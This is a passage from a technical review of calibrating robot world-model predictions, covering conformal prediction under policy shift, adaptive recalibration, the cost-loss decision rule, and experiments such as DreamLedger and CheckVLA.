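| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Without weights, coverage fell to 55.0% under the strongest shift, although the model had not changed. Learned weights restored it to 90.9%. Capping the weights at five raised the effective sample size from 73 to 125, but coverage fell to 83.8% because the capped weights no longer described the new policy. A larger effective sample size therefore does not prove that calibration is better.

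This is good evidence that a change in the mix of actions can ruin calibration, but the test of the correction was easy. No robot carried out a new policy. The researchers resampled the same 192 transitions for both calibration and testing, and they created the shift with a formula that their classifier could represent exactly. A real policy change can alter many features of the state and action at once. The method also requires the physics to stay the same and the recording to contain every kind of action that the new policy takes, because weighting cannot supply errors for a floor or movement that was never recorded.

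### Why weights degrade over long horizons

The experiment covers single steps. For a whole rollout, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step, and products of many ratios quickly become very unequal. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first 80% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.6 or 0.4. The average squared ratio under the old policy is 1.36, so for n recorded rollouts of H steps

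effective sample size ≈ n / 1.36ᴴ

With 1,000 rollouts, that is 735 after one step, 46 after ten and about two after 20. Ten times as many rollouts would add fewer than eight steps.

Mittal and Gupta point out that a one-step prediction late in a rollout needs only two ratios, one comparing how often the two policies reach the state and one comparing how likely they are to take the action there. This avoids multiplying ratios across all the earlier steps, but the first ratio is hard to estimate, and the guarantee still covers only one step. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also describes estimating such ratios as the bottleneck of earlier weighted methods when there are very many possible actions.

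States with many variables cause similar problems even without a policy. In *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026) studied simulated physical fields whose distribution changes over time. In one example, every point on a grid starts at an independent random value and drifts at the same rate. If the values drift by a tenth of a standard deviation between calibration and test, the paper's formula lowers a 90% coverage guarantee to about 84% for one grid point and 38% for 100 points, and gives no guarantee for 1,000. Actual coverage can be higher than these guarantees. Stiller et al. recommend calibrating only the quantities that matter. For a robot, by analogy, that might be the position of one foot instead of a latent code with hundreds of numbers.

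They also compared several conformal methods on fields simulated over about 20 time steps and on three sets of real measurements, including temperatures in Lake Maggiore. Only their weighted method consistently reached 90% coverage. When a test case was too unlike the calibration data, the method returned an infinite interval, which is useless for planning but is at least a clear warning. Their coverage guarantee applies only to linear equations with starting states from a known family of distributions, such as the normal, so it would not cover a robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground.

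### Adaptive conformal prediction

*Adaptive conformal prediction* does not need weights or exchangeable data. It widens the interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success:

new margin = old margin + η × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the correction. For a 90% interval, a miss adds 0.9η and a success removes 0.1η, so the margin is stable when one outcome in ten is a miss. Adding up the corrections over T forecasts gives

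average miss rate = α + (last margin − first margin)/(ηT)

If η is 0.1 °C and the margin grows by 1 °C, the miss rate is 20% over 100 forecasts or 11% over 1,000. As long as the margin stays bounded, the miss rate approaches 10% in the long run, no matter how the weather changes.

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini et al., 2026) applied a version of this rule to GenCast, AIFS ENS and NeuralGCM forecasts for 2022 to 2024. Each place, quantity and lead time was corrected separately. A five-day forecast can be checked only after five days, so the resulting correction applies only to forecasts issued after that. The raw ensembles' coverage was usually below the target. After correction, average coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days, and the method worked at lead times from one to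 15 days. CRPS hardly changed, so the better coverage did not come from needlessly wide intervals. EMOS improved calibration less, though a more carefully tuned version might have done better.

The results were weaker for extremes. On days when the actual temperature was in the top 5% for the place and date, coverage improved but stayed imperfect, and for heavy rain the gain was marginal. The guarantee concerns only the long-run average, so it does not apply to such subsets. Intervals that included every possible value on nine days out of ten and no values on the tenth would satisfy it. Correcting each place and lead time separately also discards the relationships between them, so it produces a set of intervals rather than an ensemble of realistic trajectories.

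The delay matters more for a robot than for a weather forecast. A robot that predicts 100 steps ahead gets its first feedback 100 steps later. If the floor becomes slippery, the robot will make 100 predictions at that lead time before its safety margin begins to respond. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) presents an adaptive method designed around this delay. The method checks the model's predictions over the most recent horizon and uses the result to set a controller's safety margin for the next one. It guarantees coverage over several steps, but again only as a long-run average, so a robot could still fall while the margin adjusts. In the tests by Stiller and colleagues, an adaptive method did not reach the target reliably because 20 time steps gave it too little time to adjust.

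### Recalibrating after each policy update

A more direct approach is to run the new policy and collect new errors. This also accounts for the planner's tendency to choose plans whose scores its model overestimates. In the earlier example with 20 equally good plans, a 90% interval based on all plans is ± 1.64. An interval calibrated on the chosen plans alone would be about ± 2.6, the width needed to cover 90% of their errors.

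But the new interval may change the policy again, and a conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data (*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, 2026). *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian moves away from the car, but the car's prediction model ignores this reaction. The car keeps a safety radius around the pedestrian's predicted path, based on the largest prediction error over 50 steps. A smaller radius lets the car pass closer, which makes the pedestrian deviate further from the prediction.

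When the researchers calibrated the radius only once, coverage fell to nearly zero against a target of 90%. Recalibrating after every policy update, with 1,000 new runs each time, did not prevent a similar collapse in the early rounds, because each radius came from the previous policy. Coverage recovered only when the policy stopped changing much. Their own method adds a margin for the next change:

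next radius = measured radius + β × largest change in the car's actions

where β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in those actions. This kept coverage at the target throughout. The radius settled at 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the single calibration.

A repeat of the test used a quadcopter flying among five others. The radius started at 8 m. Although the first measured radius was 1.31 m, the method reduced the radius only to 3.82 m in the first round, and it reached about 1 m by the fifth. Recalibrating without the extra margin did not cause a collapse here. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and reacted little to the change of policy, so the danger of omitting the margin depends on how strongly the surroundings respond.

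The extra margin requires a value for β, which is hard to know for a real pedestrian, and each update took hundreds of new runs. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) also recalibrates repeatedly as a controller and the agents around it adjust to each other. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), earlier work on iterative calibration proves convergence under certain conditions, but not coverage after each update. A robot would therefore need a cautious margin during the updates, when it has the least data about its new behaviour.

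## Decision experiments: when a robot should stop relying on a prediction

A robot in operation has to decide whether to act on a prediction or take time for another look. When MACURA cuts a rollout short during training, it loses only some training data. When a robot is operating, a needless look wastes time, and acting on a wrong prediction can break something. An uncertainty signal is useful during operation if it helps the robot choose better between acting and looking again.

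### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists have analysed such choices with the *cost-loss model* since the 1920s. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, describes a user who will lose L if some harmful event happens, but who can prevent the loss by paying C beforehand. If the event has probability q, protecting costs C every time and doing nothing costs qL on average. The user should therefore protect when

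q > C/L

Suppose that a robot incurs a penalty of 1 for looking again and 5 for relying on a prediction that fails. The ratio of the two penalties is 0.2, so the robot should rely on a prediction only when its chance of being right exceeds 0.8. The average penalty for relying on it is 0.5 when that chance is 0.9 and 1.5 when it is 0.7, compared with 1 for looking again.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a robot's signal is 0.9 for predictions that are right 70% of the time, the robot relies on them and its average loss is 1.5 instead of 1. A developer could find a better threshold by trial and error, even for a badly scaled signal, but would have to repeat the search whenever the losses changed.

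Cost-loss ratios vary widely between users. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. In the winter of 2001–02, ECMWF's single forecast of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall five days ahead had no value for users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble helped a much wider range of users because each could act at a different forecast probability of rain.

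Palmer and Richardson explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014) that the Brier skill score against climatology equals the forecast's economic value averaged over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1. CRPS skill also averages over every threshold that could define the event. A robot has only one ratio for a given decision, and the forecast's value at that ratio can be far from the average. For heavy rain, which fell in about 2% of cases, ECMWF's ensemble had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but its value reached about 0.6 for some users with low ratios.

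The simple model treats each decision separately. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* extends it to losses that compound and to users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. In the simple model, protection also prevents the whole loss, which is often untrue for a robot. If a second look prevents only a fraction g of failures, the rule for looking again becomes q > C/(gL). If g is 0.5, the robot in the example should look again only when the prediction has less than a 0.6 chance of being right.

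### Keeping a record of predictions

DreamLedger, the robot system that Li and colleagues modelled on meteorology's forecast records, estimates the probability that this rule requires. It works as follows:

1. Before the planner acts on a prediction, the system stores it as a *claim* with a fixed test, for example that a pushed object will stop within 4 cm of a given point.
2. When the robot observes the outcome, the system *settles* the claim as right or wrong. It discards cases in which an error in the robot's sensors or estimated position could explain the mismatch.
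3. It adds the result to a record sorted by condition, region and lead time. If a combination has fewer than 25 settled claims, the system uses a broader category.
4. For a new prediction, it combines the success rate of similar claims with current signals, such as the model's own confidence, to estimate the probability p that the claim is right.
5. If p is below a threshold, the system refuses the prediction. The robot then relies on a shorter prediction, looks again or probes the object by touch.

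The test has to allow for randomness in the world. In the pushing task, contact noise was about 3.4 cm, so even an accurate model would have failed a test with a 2.5 cm tolerance about half the time.

Li and colleagues derive the threshold

p > 1 − C_look/C_burn

where C_burn is the cost of relying on a prediction that fails. This is the cost-loss rule, although they do not use that name. On a real robot arm they measured 4.0 seconds for a look and 21.7 seconds for a failure, which gives a threshold of 0.82. For their main simulated tests they instead chose the threshold from warm-up data, so that at most 20% of the accepted predictions had failed.

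### Refusing the right predictions

On a simulated drone with a weakly trained model, DreamLedger accepted 62% fewer predictions that failed than a policy of accepting every prediction. The drone reached its goal in 68% of episodes under both policies. The reduction in failures does not show that DreamLedger refused the right predictions, because it accepted fewer predictions overall, and any system can reduce failures that way.

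Li and colleagues therefore compared DreamLedger with a system that refused the same share of predictions at random. In a simulated pushing task with ten new random seeds, DreamLedger's failure rate per accepted prediction was 4.8 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.7. It also needed 0.28 fewer probes per episode. Its success rate on the task was 2.9 points higher, but this effect was less certain, with an interval from −0.8 to 6.7. When they pooled these runs with ten earlier ones, the gain in success rate was 3.8 points and the interval excluded zero.

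In a two-dimensional navigation task, DreamLedger's failure rate was 0.3 points lower than with random refusal, a difference that could be chance, but the robot reached its goal 6 points more often. Li and colleagues also tested a version of DreamLedger that erased its record after every episode. When both versions refused equally often, the one that erased its record had a failure rate 2.7 points higher but reached the goal 7 points more often. Avoiding unreliable predictions can leave a robot short of its goal, because looking uses up its limited steps.

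Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how bad an unfinished task is compared with a failed prediction, which the researchers did not measure. They estimated that DreamLedger was better than a version that ignored past records when judging a prediction, unless an unfinished task was worse than about 110 failed predictions in navigation, or about 14 in pushing.

To check whether the predictions DreamLedger refused were worse than those it accepted, Li and colleagues made the simulated robot act on a random share of the refused ones. In ordinary navigation with a threshold of 0.7, 34% of these failed, compared with 19% of accepted predictions. After they added obstacles to one area, the failure rates were 53% and 19%. The refused predictions were worse, but in ordinary navigation about two thirds of them would have come true. Under the cost-loss rule, refusing them is worthwhile only if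 the penalty for taking a look is less than about a third of the penalty for a failure.

DreamLedger did not clearly rank predictions better than ensemble spread did. On the drone, disagreement among five models ranked them better than DreamLedger in one set of runs and about equally well in another. The two methods differed more clearly in their thresholds. With the same 20% target, DreamLedger's threshold stayed between 0.58 and 0.66 across three runs, while the threshold for ensemble disagreement was at the extreme end of its scale in two of the three. A probability based on past outcomes keeps its meaning from run to run, unlike raw spread.

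### Trials on a real arm

Li and colleagues then tested DreamLedger on a Franka robot arm that had to push objects into a marked area within 14 actions. They fixed the threshold at 0.816 and compared three systems:

| | DreamLedger | Accept everything | Refuse at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 18 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Failed accepted predictions per episode | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
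| Probes per episode | 3.24 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Average time per episode | 163 s | 117 s | 105 s |

DreamLedger took longer and did not reduce failures. Its lower completion rate could easily be due to chance with so few trials. The random system also refused far less often, so the comparison does not control for the number of refusals.

The probing movement caused part of the problem because it could stop short of a slippery object. In two of DreamLedger's three unfinished tasks, the robot spent all 14 actions on probes. From the 28th episode onwards, the researchers made the movement push further. DreamLedger then completed 11 of 11 tasks, while the other two systems completed 11 of 12 and 12 of 12.

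The threshold was also based on an outdated probe time of 4 seconds. After the repair, a probe took 27.4 seconds on average, about as long as an ordinary push. If a failure still lost the robot 21.7 seconds, a probe would take more time than the failure it was meant to prevent, so the cost-loss rule would never recommend one.

The third unfinished task shows how slowly a success rate based on a long record can fall. For cylinders, DreamLedger started with 52 correct predictions out of 52. One more came true, and then twelve in a row missed by 5 to 6 cm. The success rate fell just below the threshold only after the twelfth miss, to 53/65, or 0.815, with one action left. With ten times as many successes at the start, it would have taken 118 failures. A rate based on only the last 20 outcomes would have crossed the threshold after four failures, but it would have been much less precise.

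### Prediction error and task risk

DreamLedger's claims concern something the planner uses, such as where an object will stop, whereas disagreement between models has no such link to the task. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Zhaohui Wang (2026), who did not write *Certified World Models*, tested whether this disagreement can still keep a robot safe.

A simulated robot crossed a 10-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it sensed with *lidar*, a laser that measures distances. The planner compared 50 action sequences, each ten steps long, and minimised

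cost = distance to the goal + λ × risk

(The full cost also includes a small penalty for large actions.) Only the definition of risk changed between tests. One version used the models' disagreement, as MOPO does. The others used the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle, the predicted time until the robot came too close to one, or a small network trained on past collisions. Each setting ran on the same 200 episodes, with these collision rates:

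| Penalty weight λ | Disagreement | Network trained on collisions | Time to collision | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, while the signals tied to obstacles cut it to between 1% and 14%. The increase is less certain than the reductions, because two independent samples of 200 episodes would differ by eight points or more about 8% of the time by chance. Using the same episodes for both conditions makes the comparison somewhat stronger. There was no sign that the penalty made the robot safer.

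The reason is that prediction error and task risk are different quantities. If a robot's predicted position is uncertain by 20 cm in an empty hall, with the nearest wall 3 m away, the risk of a collision is practically zero. In a corridor, the uncertainty might be only 2 cm, but if the planned path leaves a gap of 1 cm, the robot has a 31% chance of hitting the wall on that side. A planner that penalises uncertainty would choose the corridor, even though a collision is much more likely there.

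Wang's measurements fit this explanation. Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, because the models could predict a moving obstacle well once the robot had seen it. The penalty therefore did little to keep the robot away from the obstacles it was most likely to hit.

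Better calibration would not have solved the problem, since all the models passed a calibration test. But the experiment leaves open whether ensembles can be useful for safety. The cost-loss model uses the probability of the harmful event, which an ensemble can estimate as the fraction of its members that hit an obstacle. In the corridor, that fraction would be about 31%. Wang did not test this approach and instead penalised how much the members disagreed.

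More accurate models did not produce better plans either. One model had half the mean squared error of another but earned an equivalent reward. Wang argues that this happened because much of the error was common to all the plans. If a model places the robot 30 cm too far forward whichever plan it follows, the best plan usually still looks best. Errors matter when they are large compared with the differences between plans. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) builds a procedure on this idea. The procedure treats two actions as indistinguishable if their predicted scores differ by no more than twice the model's error, and runs extra rollouts only for actions that are indistinguishable from the best one.

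The successful signals had advantages that a real robot might lack. The smallest-distance signal compared predicted positions with a map of the obstacles' current positions, and a collision is defined by distance. The trained network learned from about 50,000 labelled examples, which would be expensive to collect if the collisions were real. Wang warns that too large a penalty can keep a robot from reaching its goal.

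Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't observe everything and the harm jumps at a sharp boundary, as in a collision. Uncertainty penalties work better in fully observed tasks with smooth dynamics. The conclusion is therefore compatible with results such as RWM-U's, where a penalty of the right size gave stable walking. For a new task, Wang recommends measuring how well a signal predicts the harmful outcome before using it as a penalty, and rejecting the signal if the correlation is below 0.3.

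### Checking predictions as observations arrive

A robot can also start acting and compare the prediction with what its camera then records, which is useful for policies that plan many actions at once. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a *vision-language-action* policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into a block of 50 actions lasting five seconds. Normally the policy doesn't use new images until the block ends, so if an object slips from the gripper, the robot carries on as if it were still holding it.

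CheckVLA adds a separate world model that predicts compressed versions of the next few images from the latest image and the planned actions. A small network turns recent mismatches between predicted and observed images into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the policy rewrites the remaining actions in the block. Liu and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using the highest score in each successful episode, so that at most 5% of episodes that would have succeeded anyway get a first intervention. The guarantee does not cover missed failures, later interventions or changed conditions.

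On simulated kitchen tasks, CheckVLA succeeded 36.1% of the time, compared with 27.6% for a system that replanned at regular intervals with about the same number of policy calls. Better timing accounted for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point difference. The rest came from adjusting how much of the old plan to keep and from adding a memory of earlier stages.

Liu and colleagues also disturbed the robot during tasks, for example by pushing an object, and measured how often each signal gave a warning in time for a repair. All the signals had a false alarm rate of about 5%.

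| Signal | When it is available | Timely warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among sampled action plans | Before each block | 64.8% |
| Classifier using the policy's internal features | Before each block | 68.6% |
| Mismatch with a prediction that ignores the actions | During the block | 48.6% |
| Mismatch with a prediction that uses the planned actions | During the block | 77.9% |

New observations alone were therefore not enough. Without the planned actions, the world model could not distinguish a change the robot had caused from a failure, and its warnings were worse than those available beforehand.

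In episodes without added disturbances, 48% of failures occurred when the policy's uncertainty was low but the mismatch score was high. Episodes with high policy uncertainty made up 23% of the total and only 26% of the failures, so flagging them caught barely more failures than flagging the same number of episodes at random. Policy uncertainty measures uncertainty about which actions to take, not the spread of a world model's predictions.

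Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar check on a real robot in *When to Trust Imagination*. Their system uses a *world action model*, which predicts the robot's actions and the resulting video together. A small network, the *verifier*, receives the predicted video, the latest real image, the remaining actions and the instruction. It estimates whether the remaining actions will still work, and the robot replans if the verifier's confidence falls below 0.5. Each check takes 0.015 seconds, compared with 1.9 seconds for a check that reruns the full model.

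On six tasks with a two-armed Unitree robot, the results were:

| Method | Success | Average time | Plans per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replan every 16 actions | 65.8% | 84 s | 25.4 |
| Replan every 64 actions | 61.7% | 39 s | 6.4 |
| Replan when the verifier's confidence is low | 75.0% | 41 s | 6.6 |

With the verifier, the robot's success rate was 13 points higher than with the 64-action schedule, while it made almost the same number of plans, so the gain came from when it replanned. *Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports about the same gain, 13.3 points, on difficult real-robot tasks with a method that also monitors execution to decide when to replan.

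In simulation, the verifier's advantage was much smaller. Across 50 tasks with randomised scenes, it succeeded 88.2% of the time, while the 64-action schedule succeeded 87.4% of the time. Measuring only how much the predicted and real images differed gave 85.1 to 85.4%, which was worse than not checking at all. The size of the difference can be a poor guide because a harmless change in appearance can trigger a needless replan, and a small shift in an object's position can ruin a grasp.

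The verifier's confidence is also not a calibrated probability that the task will succeed. Wang and colleagues applied the verifier to simulated runs that followed the fixed 64-action schedule. The failure rate was 77.8% when it recommended replanning, but still 31.6% when it recommended continuing. If a new plan took two seconds, reliably prevented failure and saved a 40-second task, the cost-loss rule would favour replanning at any failure probability above 5%, which would include many of the cases where the verifier recommended continuing. But a new plan does not reliably prevent failure. In the randomised simulations, robots that replanned every 16 actions succeeded less often than those that replanned every 64.

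### Signals before and after the robot acts

Both checks need part of the outcome, so they can't help a robot choose between plans it has not yet tried. Signals available before the first movement include ensemble spread, DreamLedger's record, the value estimates that Du and colleagues use in ELVIS to limit how far the planner looks ahead, and the error growth rate that set the observation times in the Lorenz-96 test. Only these kinds of signals can prevent an irreversible first action, such as stepping off a ledge. But they miss anything that happens after the robot commits to a plan, and they can miss a change in the physics that the model has not learned to detect, as disagreement did on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor.

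Even a correct warning takes time to act on. CheckVLA needs about 0.3 seconds to produce new actions, and in that time an arm moving at half a metre per second travels another 15 cm.

A robot that rejects a prediction beforehand also needs a fallback. *When Should a World Model Move?* (2026) uses persistence, the assumption that nothing changes. It accepts the model's predicted change only if that change beats persistence under the loss that matters for the task. This applies the meteorologists' test of skill to a single decision.

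A later warning can prevent less of the loss. Suppose again that failure causes a loss of 5 and replanning a loss of 1, but the robot has already lost 3 by the time it detects a mismatch. Replanning can then save at most 2, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of failure exceeds 50%, compared with 20% at the start.
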